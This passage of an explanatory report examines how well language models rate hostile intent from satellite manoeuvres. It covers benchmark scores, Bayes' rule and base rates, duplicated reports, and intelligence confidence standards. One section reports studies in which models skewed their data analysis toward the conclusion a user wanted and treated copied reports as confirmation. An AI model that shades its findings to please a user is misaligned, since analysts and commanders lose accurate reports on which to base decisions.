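For satellite A's burn of 0.365 metres per second, a typical error by Qwen3 (32B) would be less than 2 millimetres per second. The weak models had errors close to 100%, as an estimate a thousand times too small would. But the judge could extract usable numbers from fewer than half of Qwen3's answers, and the others may have been worse. QwQ's median error of zero is even more doubtful. Its number was exactly right in 33 of its 60 scored answers, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it often repeated figures already given in the scenario.

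Gemma-3 (27B) got more than half of the intent questions right even though its typical numerical error was 85%, so it probably didn't reach those answers by careful orbital calculation. It may have relied on the reports, or on rough features of the orbit that needed little arithmetic. Running the same questions without the reports would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers give no results for such a run. Which explanation is right matters for satellite A, because a model that relies mainly on the reports could rate A differently if the analyst had left out the anonymous post about A "hunting" B.

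### How much weight the percentages can bear

The percentages in the table have different denominators because Liu and colleagues excluded empty answers. Qwen3 (32B) has a threat accuracy of 49.38%, which fits 40 correct answers out of 81 but no whole number out of 92. This suggests 11 of its answers went unscored. GPT-OSS's 59.09% fits 52 out of 88, and Gemma-3 (27B) appears to have answered all 92 questions and got 43 right.

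If blank answers counted as wrong, Qwen3 (32B) would drop to 43% and fall behind Gemma-3 (27B), which would stay at 47%. GPT-OSS would score 57%. We can't tell how many questions QwQ answered, because its 66.67% could be two thirds of many different totals, but it would keep its lead over GPT-OSS only if it had answered more than 78 of the 92. On intent, Qwen3's 67.74% fits 42 right out of 62, and GPT-OSS's 64.62% fits 42 out of 65, so the two models may have got the same number right, with Qwen3 ahead only because it left more questions blank.

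DeepSeek-R1 is the extreme case, answering only 99 of the 399 questions because its long reasoning used up the available space before it reached an answer. Its 50% score on threat therefore covers only a small, perhaps easier, part of the test.

A missing rating is less likely to mislead a commander than a wrong rating, so it may be reasonable to treat blanks separately from wrong ones. But an analyst who needs a rating would still want to know how often the system fails to give one.

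The number of questions is also small. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a score is the 95% interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For GPT-OSS, p is 0.59 and n is 88, so the margin is about 10 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 49% to 69%. The same calculation gives about 38% to 60% for Qwen3 (32B) and about 11% to 26% for Llama-3. GPT-OSS is therefore clearly better than Llama-3 at matching these references, but its lead over Qwen3 could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also say that small differences are not decisive. Comparing the two models question by question would be a more sensitive test, but it would require each model's mark on every question.

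Even this interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but AstroMind's scenarios mostly come in groups of five of the same kind, and a model that misinterprets one docking may misinterpret the others too. The interval also does not allow for mistakes by the judge or for differences between simulated and real satellites.

Liu and colleagues don't separate the models' false alarms (harmless acts rated as threatening) from their missed threats (hostile acts rated as harmless), so their results can't show whether any of the nine models tends to exaggerate danger. For a commander, this is the most important omission, because two models with the same accuracy can pose different risks. If two models each get 36 of 90 questions wrong, both are 60% accurate, but one that only raises false alarms could push country Y towards a needless confrontation, while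 one that only misses threats could leave Y's satellite exposed.

AstroMind also reports no confidence scores and doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. A model that is wrong 40% of the time might still be useful if it reported lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The researchers call the lack of a human baseline "the most glaring gap" in their work. No trained analysts answered the same questions, so 59% could be better than a professional would score or much worse. Human scores would also help to show how much the reference ratings depend on opinion. If experienced analysts matched them only 70% of the time, a model's score of 67% would look impressive, but there would be less reason to treat the reference ratings as correct.

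AstroMind also doesn't test models against an adversary who is trying to fool them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, although it does include rumours and contradictory reports. An operator who wants to hide an attack could, for example, announce a repair mission and fly exactly as a repair craft would.

### A prompt that tells the model to check its work

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the results with a longer prompt, which they call the Reasoning Loop. The model first lists the known quantities and limits, then chooses its formulas. It calculates one step at a time, checking the units at each step. Finally, it checks whether the result is physically plausible and, if not, returns to its assumptions. For example, it should do so if it gets a delta-v of 10 kilometres per second from a chemical thruster, because a satellite could not normally carry enough fuel for that.

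The researchers tested the prompting method on three models with 8 billion parameters each. Their abstract says it helps "consistently", but the detailed results are mixed. Llama-3 answered 26 of 92 threat questions correctly, up from 17, but it got only one more question right on intent, and its numerical error rose slightly. DeepSeek-R1's threat accuracy rose from 50% to 59%. However, the researchers had also doubled the amount of text it could handle at once, and it answered 248 questions instead of 99, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from the prompt.

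Qwen3 (8B) is the most informative of the three because the Reasoning Loop improved its physics but not its threat ratings. Its median numerical error fell from 5% to 1.6%, while its threat accuracy hardly changed, going from 45.45% to 44.71%. However, this result comes from only one small model on one test.

### Why some systems score above 98%

Jing and colleagues reported 99.9% accuracy in 2025 with a model of about 6 billion parameters, smaller than all but one of those in AstroMind. They simulated 50,688 cases of a spacecraft approaching a space station, and another 8,448 with disturbances added. They then fine-tuned two versions of ChatGLM, a Chinese language model. The best result came from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

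The simulated cases came from experts' knowledge, so the model learned the experts' rules, and it applied them almost perfectly, scoring 99.9%. The test included no real spacecraft with a known purpose, so the score can't show whether those rules are right.

A score that high also implies that the simulated cases were rarely ambiguous. Suppose that 1,000 satellites make the same first move as satellite A, and that no other evidence distinguishes them. If 900 are relocating, 80 are inspecting a neighbour and 20 are preparing an attack, a classifier achieves its highest accuracy by answering "relocating" every time. It will be right in 90% of cases but miss all 20 attacks, and more training cannot raise its accuracy without new evidence. A system can reach 99.9% only if nearly every case contains evidence that identifies the correct label, which real cases may not.

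Training also partly explains the contrast with AstroMind. Jing and colleagues trained their model on the categories it would have to recognise, whereas the models in AstroMind had no such training and often answered in their own words. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the smaller model understands satellites better.

Most earlier classifiers of satellite intent work only with motion data and don't use a language model. *A Survey on Intention Recognition and Orbital Game of Space Non-Cooperative Targets* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes some programs that compare a track with stored templates and others that combine pieces of evidence using rules of probability. More recent ones use neural networks, which learn the patterns from examples. The survey treats recognition as a step towards choosing how to evade, defend against or strike back at the other spacecraft, so a wrong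 label could have serious consequences.

One neural network, described in *Orbital Behavior Intention Recognition for Space Non-Cooperative Targets Under Multiple Constraints* (2025), reached 98.6%. Its categories come from the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, the standard description of how one satellite appears to move when seen from a neighbour in a nearly circular orbit. Within the plane of the orbit, and with a convenient starting point, the visitor's path is

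x = C − B cos(nt)

y = 2B sin(nt) − (3/2)nCt + E

where x is the visitor's height above the neighbour, y is its distance ahead, t is time and n is the rate at which the neighbour circles the Earth, in radians per unit of time. B sets the size of an oval that the visitor traces once per orbit. C is its average difference in height, which makes the whole oval drift forwards or backwards, and E is a starting offset. For satellite A, C is minus 10 kilometres, which gives a forward drift of about 94 kilometres a day, as before.

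The study defines six "intentions" from such paths: two ways of staying near the neighbour, two of circling it while passing, and two of simply passing by. All six describe only the shape of a path, so the network could correctly label a satellite as passing by its neighbour without helping the analyst work out why. The data are simulated, but the researchers made them more realistic by adding measurement errors and limiting when the neighbour could observe the visiting satellite. They criticise earlier work for relying on idealised data and for dividing intentions too finely; one earlier scheme had 11, some of which differed only in the shape of a flyby.

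*An intelligent hierarchical recognition method for long-term orbital maneuvering intention* (2025) combines a series of short-term labels into one long-term intention, which is closer to what an analyst does over weeks of tracking. It reports a success rate of over 90%, even with some observation errors. But such a system can still go wrong when a real operator behaves in a way its designers didn't foresee. *Intention-Aware Model Predictive Control for Orbital Pursuit-Evasion Games* makes a similar criticism, that most methods either classify the shape of a path or assume the other craft follows a known control law, which limits what they can predict when that craft's policy is unknown.

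A test of hostile intent can end up measuring proximity instead, as a student project published on US Space Command's website shows. *Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses two satellites' orbits to calculate how close they will come. It also estimates the chances of collision, jamming, grappling and attack with directed energy, using what the user knows about the other satellite's equipment. The students considered dividing the surrounding space into zones with different levels of hostility, but chose a simpler rule that counts any satellite coming within a set distance as hostile. They report that the program met its target of 80% for inferring intent on data they had generated themselves.

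That rule would class a craft arriving to refuel a satellite as hostile if somebody set the radius too wide, and it would miss a jammer on the ground. The students present their design as a starting point and say that it needs testing on real data. Its calculations would be useful unchanged if the output were worded "able to reach and grapple B by 19 March", which describes capability, not intent.

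### Newer models and newer tests

Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They had in mind models small enough to run aboard a satellite, where computing power is limited and the data may be too sensitive to send elsewhere. An analyst on the ground could use a much larger model. AstroMind's scores are a poor guide to how the frontier models of late 2026 would perform, because those models are far more capable than any of the nine in the table.

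Their arithmetic would almost certainly be better, especially with access to orbit software. The threat scores are harder to predict. Intent accuracy rose from 38% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 68% with the 32-billion-parameter version, but threat accuracy rose only from 45% to 49%, which is well within the margin of error. Gemma-3 showed a large gain on threat, from 26% to 47%, so larger models may well do better there too. But some disagreements with the references could remain however capable the model is, because a sensible person might equally choose "high" where the reference answer is "medium", and there is no way to tell which one the examiners had in mind.

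Several newer tests concern space but measure other skills. Linghu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Layered Data Synthesis for Domain Adaptation of LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3 (8B) on about 230,000 questions and answers about tracking and assessing objects in orbit, some of them on threat assessment. On a separate set of 1,644 questions, judges preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's 82% of the time. Its answers also shared many more words with the reference answers, but word overlap is a poor way to mark a threat rating, because "the threat is high" and "the threat is low" share three of their four words. Another language model had written both the training answers and the references, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model's style more closely.

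*AstroAgentBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can plan space missions, for example by scheduling observations or designing a group of satellites. Planning is much easier to test than threat rating, partly because a program can check whether a plan obeys the rules and how much it achieves, while no equivalent check exists for a threat rating.

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, 2026) uses a language model to turn an operator's command into a plan for a proximity operation, and leaves the path to physics software. The study also measures how well the model recovers "intent", meaning what the operator asked for. This is much easier to establish than what a foreign government wants, because the operator states it in the command.

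A language model can still misread a command. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, converted 75 of 100 commands into plans exactly. When a checking program sent errors back for the model to correct, the total rose to 88 after two rounds, and further rounds didn't help. The checker could accept a plan that was valid in form but didn't match the command, and the physics software would then calculate an accurate path for the wrong mission.

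None of these tests requires a frontier model to rate the threat from a foreign satellite. The *AMOS 2026 Program* (2026), for the AMOS Conference in September 2026, lists work on closely related problems. The company Privateer has a poster on combining open-source intelligence with language models to anticipate events in orbit, and Tiffany Phan of the University of Texas at Austin has a talk on threat assessment that considers social and technical context as well as orbits.

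## Inferring hostile intent from ambiguous evidence

Even a correctly calculated orbit does not establish a satellite's purpose, because owners with different purposes can choose the same orbit. An analyst therefore has to estimate how likely the evidence would be under each explanation and how common each explanation is to begin with, then combine the two estimates using Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

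The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. To find the odds that an approach is hostile, take the odds before seeing the evidence and multiply them by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the approach were hostile than if it were harmless:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

H is the hypothesis that the approach is hostile, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. P(H), the probability of H before considering E, is the base rate, or how common hostile approaches are. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds. Satellite A's first burn has a ratio of 1 if attackers and relocating satellites are equally likely to make it.

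Suppose a system flags 90% of hostile approaches and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose also that 1 approach in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 approaches, 100 are hostile and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged approaches, about 8%, are hostile.

The table repeats the calculation for two other base rates. All of these numbers are invented.

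| Base rate | Hostile and flagged, per 10,000 approaches | Harmless and flagged | Chance that a flagged approach is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. An officer who hears that it "catches 90% of attacks" could easily think a flag means a 90% chance of attack, which is wrong in every row.

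*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, calculates how accurate a flag must be. At a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio must reach 99 before a flag is right half the time. To meet that threshold, a system that catches 90% of hostile approaches could flag only about 0.9% of harmless ones. The same limit applies to human judgement.

The proportion of hostile cases also affects how to interpret benchmark scores. Roughly one in five AstroMind scenarios involves an uninvited approach, a capture, an attack or something similar, which is close to the rate in the bottom row. If hostile approaches are much rarer in orbit, a system whose flags were mostly right on the benchmark could still produce mostly false alarms there.

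### Why nobody knows the rate for satellites

Calculating a base rate requires counting all approaches and the hostile ones among them, and people could reasonably disagree about both counts. A pass at 50 kilometres may or may not count as an approach, and eavesdropping may or may not count as hostile. Owners also rarely confirm what a satellite was for, so cases such as Luch's tour of the geostationary ring never get a definite label. The published record can't supply a reliable rate either, because it over-represents manoeuvres that worried somebody.

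Physical attack is easier to define, but Suess noted that no country had yet attacked another's satellite in this way. The true rate of attack could still be above zero. If analysts had records of 300 independent approaches without an attack, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 3/300, or 1 in 100. That limit would apply only to conditions like those in the records, and the rate could jump at the start of a war.

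An analyst can choose a narrower group, such as Russian military satellites that match the orbit of a satellite owned by a company supplying Ukraine. This group is more relevant to ICEYE-X36 but may contain only one case. It is more honest to calculate the result for several base rates. If a satellite rates as "high" only when the assumed base rate is 1 in 5, readers can then see that the rating depends on that assumption.

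### Whether models can do the calculation

The best current models can combine evidence almost perfectly when the prompt gives them all the probabilities. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models 2,976 small puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompts stated every relevant rate, so each puzzle had one exact answer. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right when the reports erred independently.

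Models do worse on less tidy problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested them on numerical and qualitative examples and found that they "generally violate Bayes' rule" when updating their beliefs. The order of questions can also matter. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) asked two older models which of two hospital workers was the doctor, after revealing that one had performed surgery. Both models came close to Bayes' rule, as people do. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to estimate how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, its final answer was 100% in all 210 sessions. When the estimate came last, its typical answer was 95%.

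Nobody can supply the probabilities for a foreign satellite, so the model has to estimate them from its training and any reports in the prompt. Errors in those reports can therefore matter more than errors in arithmetic.

Copied reports, repeated rumours and leading questions have misled language models in experiments, though those experiments covered subjects such as invented people and hospital prices, not satellites. A satellite's operator could plausibly deceive the models too, but the evidence for this is only indirect.

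### Several reports from one source

Suppose three reports each suggest that an approach is hostile, and each is three times as likely to appear if the approach is hostile as if it is not. If 1 in 100 approaches is hostile, three independent reports raise the probability to about 21%, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 27. If two of the reports copy the third, the probability is about 3%.

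In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models notice the difference. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed reports of these claims to invented news outlets. The models had to judge each claim true or false. The table shows how often they accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
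|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, even with the note. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, acceptance rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which could be chance, and fell to zero with the note. But it accepted three differently worded reports every time, although nothing in the prompt established that they were independent. When a note described them as rewrites of one story, its acceptance rate was still 36%.

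*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some contrary evidence, finding that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. Reworded copies may therefore be the greater danger, and an analyst would often find them because news outlets rewrite each other's stories. The same study warns that agreement among several AI agents adds less evidence than it seems to if they share a model or a source of documents.

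One remedy is to remove copies before the model sees them. In a test on about 15,000 real news articles with planted claims, Metales and colleagues reduced phi4's acceptance of copied falsehoods from around 60% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. However, their text-comparison software detected none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second method, which checks whether a report introduces new names, detected most such rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a shared source.

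Another remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but Shao and colleagues found that this can make its answers less accurate. When each source's three reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and so ignored useful evidence, which typically moved their answers about 20 percentage points away from the right one. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports erred independently, but more accurate when they were pure copies.

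In satellite tracking, three telescopes owned by one company can make partly independent measurements, but three articles about one measurement add almost no new evidence. A system needs information about how each report was produced, and the publisher's name doesn't provide it.

### Rumours, official statements and deception

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. When the researchers attributed the facts to sources, the models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

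Preferring official sources can also be a mistake. The government sources in this experiment were bodies such as civil registries, which have little reason to lie about a person's date of birth. But a government that is about to attack a satellite has a strong reason to describe the attacking satellite as an inspector. In rating threats, the owner's announcement may deserve less trust than a hobbyist's telescope observation.

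Attackers can make a piece of evidence useless by imitating harmless operators. Suppose 60% of harmless operators announce a satellite's relocation in advance, but only 6% of attackers do. By Bayes' rule, an announcement then lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of ten. If attackers learn to announce relocations just as often, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and an announcement no longer changes the odds. A model that still relied on the old pattern would wrongly lower its threat rating.

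An operator may also want to deceive others into thinking it is more dangerous than it is. If Russia approached ICEYE-X36 to send a message or to make it waste fuel, as some observers thought, a rating of "high" followed by an evasive manoeuvre might be what Russia wanted.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Metales and colleagues, who planted false claims. When the attacker rewrote the reports and added invented details, phi4 accepted 34% of the false claims even after filtering. The researchers say the problem is unsolved when outlets coordinate a false story without copying one another. They did not test deception through a satellite's movements.

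### Questions that presuppose a threat

Asking a model to explain why satellite A is a threat to B, instead of whether it is one, presupposes a threat even though the evidence is the same. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested the effect of such wording using about 13,000 claims in health, science and general knowledge. Their questions ranged from neutral ones to demands for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall and 37–70% when the demand was strongest. They did slightly better than the same models without reasoning but gave fewer neutral answers, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

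A user's stated goal can also change how a model analyses data. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated hospital data in which a merger had raised prices, and asked about the merger's effect. Some prompts asked the model to determine the effect, while others began "I want to show that" and named a conclusion. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording often moved furthest towards the requested conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that there had been none.

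Newer models may be less prone to this, but the result is a reason not to assume that greater capability solves the problem. An analyst can easily guard against it by asking the model to show that there is a threat, then asking it to show that there isn't. If it finds good reasons for both, the evidence probably doesn't settle the matter.

### A test during a real war

In March 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the opening days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised what happened. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news published before each one. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The researchers kept several outlets' accounts of the same event because a real forecaster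 would see them too.

The models answered 42 questions that later events could settle, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping, and gave a probability each time. They also answered five broader questions at every moment, which the researchers did not score. For the 42 questions, the score was

1 − average of |p − y|

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event had happened by the cutoff and 0 if it had not. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

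The models averaged 0.72, with individual models between 0.63 and 0.75. Scores were highest on economic questions, at 0.79. They averaged 0.74 on the outbreak of fighting, and 0.67 both on the war's spread to other countries and on political signals. Li and colleagues conclude that models trace clear economic effects more reliably than they interpret ambiguous strategic intent.

This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. There were only nine economic questions and seven on political signals, and some of the economic ones were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The scoring method also rewards overstatement. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the results, and they treat the scores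 as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning.

The first moment studied, 27 February, is the most relevant to satellites. The United States had massed forces near Iran while talks continued in Geneva, and these preparations, like a satellite's approach, were consistent with both a bluff and an attack. Responses from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress and tended to treat the build-up as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's response was that the build-up had gone too far for diplomacy to remain the main strategy. The strikes came the next day.

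Claude scored 0.81 at that moment, against 0.63 for GPT-5.4. But on the questions for 3 March about the war's further expansion, it scored 0.35, the lowest of the five. Its success in one ambiguous situation was therefore a poor guide to its performance in another. The questions were also about what would happen, which can be checked against events, rather than what anyone secretly intended.

### The case for using a model anyway

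Human analysts make many of the same mistakes. *CogBias* (2026), which reviews research on cognitive bias, reports that people's neglect of base rates is a robust finding. People who favour a hypothesis also tend to give more weight to evidence that fits it, and to read ambiguous evidence as confirming it. Experts without an obvious stake can still disagree widely. Allen and Peterson describe a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data and reached substantially different results. A model that neglects base rates might still improve on current practice, but only a direct comparison with analysts could show whether it does.

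A missed attack may also cost far more than a false alarm. In the simplest case, a response is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability of an attack, F is the cost of responding to a harmless approach and M is the cost of failing to respond to a hostile one. If M is 20 times F, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%. A flagged approach with an 8% chance of being hostile is then worth acting on, even though 11 out of 12 such flags are false alarms.

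This is a good argument for a sensitive warning system, but the threshold depends on the response, because F is much larger for a military alert than for extra telescope time. The harm from a missed attack doesn't justify reporting a higher probability than the evidence supports. If the chance is 8%, a commander needs to know that to choose a suitable response.

Language models can also list alternative explanations in seconds, including ones a tired analyst might overlook. This matters because an analyst who considers only inspection and attack can't conclude that a satellite is relocating. But the list doesn't show which explanation is most likely.

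### Do structured methods help?

Intelligence analysts use a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to avoid settling on one explanation too early. They list the possible explanations, then mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models generate hypotheses in advance, includes it among several such techniques. An analyst might fill in part of the matrix for Cosmos 2612 like this:

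| Evidence | Inspection | Interference with data | Physical attack | Intimidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matched the target's orbit and speed | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The target's operator supplies Ukraine | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It used a lot of fuel | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent, in Suess's view |
| No one has reported an effect on the target | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent so far | Consistent |

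The matrix shows that the first two rows, the most alarming ones, do little to separate the explanations, which is a useful check for a person or a model. But the marks don't show how strong each piece of evidence is. The absence of a reported effect is weak evidence against interference, because the operator might not have noticed the effect or might have kept it quiet. The matrix also leaves out base rates, and three reports copied from one source could fill three rows as if they were separate evidence. An analyst who only counted the marks could repeat the errors that Bayes' rule is meant to prevent.

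Software can make such comparisons easier without making them more accurate. *GroundWork* (2026) uses language models to extract arguments from documents, so that an analyst can compare two competing judgements against them. Its developers evaluated it with example scenarios and experts' opinions. Such an evaluation can show that analysts find a tool useful, but not that it improves their conclusions.

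Edmondson proposed pairing language models with Bayesian networks, which represent base rates and the dependence between pieces of evidence. Guo and colleagues list these networks among the established methods for recognising a spacecraft's intention. But a network's estimates are only as good as the probabilities in it, which for satellites would come mostly from expert guesses or simulations.

Bayesian networks are not always the best choice, even with plentiful data. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applied them to 694,442 human forecasts on 303 questions whose outcomes were known. The networks separated events that happened from events that didn't better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But a weighted average of the forecasters' own probabilities, adjusted to be less cautious, did better than the networks. Martin's networks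 combined features of the forecasts, such as each forecaster's past accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about networks that weigh clues to a satellite's purpose.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which the language model only estimates how well each new observation fits each possible outcome, and a program applies Bayes' rule. To avoid counting the same evidence several times when observations are related, the program can raise each likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the three reports from the earlier example would raise a 1% probability to about 5%, which is between the results for independent reports and for copies of a single report. The right power depends on how closely the reports are related, and the researchers chose theirs using the same sample they tested it on. However, the method records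 every estimate, so an analyst can find the one that most affected the result.

Some evidence also links particular habits of reasoning to accurate forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 written forecasts for 60 patterns of reasoning. The scores predicted accuracy modestly for single forecasts (a correlation of 0.19) and better for forecasters over a season (0.51). They identified weak forecasters more reliably than they identified the very best ones. Human raters tended to give long explanations higher ratings, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. An earlier study cited in the paper found that comparing a case with similar past cases was among the strongest signs of an accurate forecaster. These are correlations, so they don't prove that making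 analysts or models follow the same steps would improve their judgement.

Presenting the numbers as counts has more direct support. *CogBias* reports that this format reduces base-rate neglect in both people and language models. "Of 1,080 approaches like this one, about 90 would be hostile" is harder to misread than "the system detects 90% of hostile approaches", if it also states the assumed base rate.

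## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Even careful threat ratings are sometimes wrong, so a commander needs to know how far to rely on them. A confidence score is supposed to help, but its meaning is often unclear. If a model rates satellite A's threat as "high" and adds "confidence: 90%", one officer might conclude that an attack is 90% likely, another that the evidence is strong, and a third that the model assigns a 90% probability to its label being correct.

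### Severity, likelihood and analytic confidence

Severity is how much harm an event would do, likelihood is how probable it is, and analytic confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support a judgement. The loss of satellite B's military communications would be equally severe for country Y whether the chance of it were 1% or 60%.

Likelihood and analytic confidence are easy to mix up. An analyst who knows that a coin is fair can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who knows almost nothing about satellite A might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate a lot. An officer who sees only "50%" can't tell the two cases apart, even though it may be worth waiting for more evidence in the second.

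A label such as "high" usually mixes severity with likelihood, so an analyst could reasonably call a threat high and an attack very unlikely.

### What Directive 203 requires

US intelligence agencies have common rules for expressing uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive does not mention AI, but it covers every analytic product, including any in which an analyst relies on a model's rating.

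For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

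The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and analysts who mix them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. Some bands are wide. For example, "likely" covers both 56% and 79%. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, which could matter for satellites, because a 1 in 200 chance of an attack and a 1 in 20,000 chance may call for different precautions.

An analyst's confidence in a judgement may rest on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could therefore report the invented 15% from earlier for satellite A in two sentences: "It is very unlikely that A will stop within 50 km of B in the next 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests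 on one day of tracking and an announcement by A's owner."

Other rules concern the reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts should identify their sources and describe what affects the sources' quality, such as age, completeness, bias, motive and possible deception. For A, they would point out that country X has an interest in how others interpret the move. Analysts should also distinguish assumptions from evidence. When a conclusion depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, they should say so and explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong.

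Analysts should also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event could do great harm. Both conditions apply to A. For each alternative, they should name indicators, which are observable developments, such as a second burn before A passes B, that would make that alternative more or less likely.

These rules make a rating easier to question, but its probabilities can still be inaccurate. Agencies must review their products against the standards, yet the directive sets no method for checking whether events that analysts called "likely" happened 55–80% of the time. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding methods from probabilistic forecasting to the agencies' existing techniques, including better ways to design questions and quantify uncertainty.

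### Unexplained confidence in the 2002 Iraq estimate

Many of these rules respond to an intelligence failure. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The CIA released an unclassified version a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between that version and the classified original.

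The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the parts of the US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq that the White House released in July 2003. The estimate's key judgements end with a list of confidence levels, in which the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use them. But elsewhere in the estimate they admitted having "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, which they thought was probably between 100 and 500 tonnes. Searchers found no such stockpile after the invasion.

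The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes. This suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had hidden weapons before, but it meant that a lack of evidence did little to lower the agencies' confidence. An analyst could make the same mistake with satellite A by treating the lack of any sign of a weapon as evidence that one is well hidden.

The only entry under moderate confidence was that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009". The first part was right and the second was wrong, but both had the same confidence level. The entry also combined a confidence level with a likelihood, which Directive 203 now forbids in a single sentence. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. It considered the evidence inadequate and thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying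 to buy were most likely for artillery rockets.

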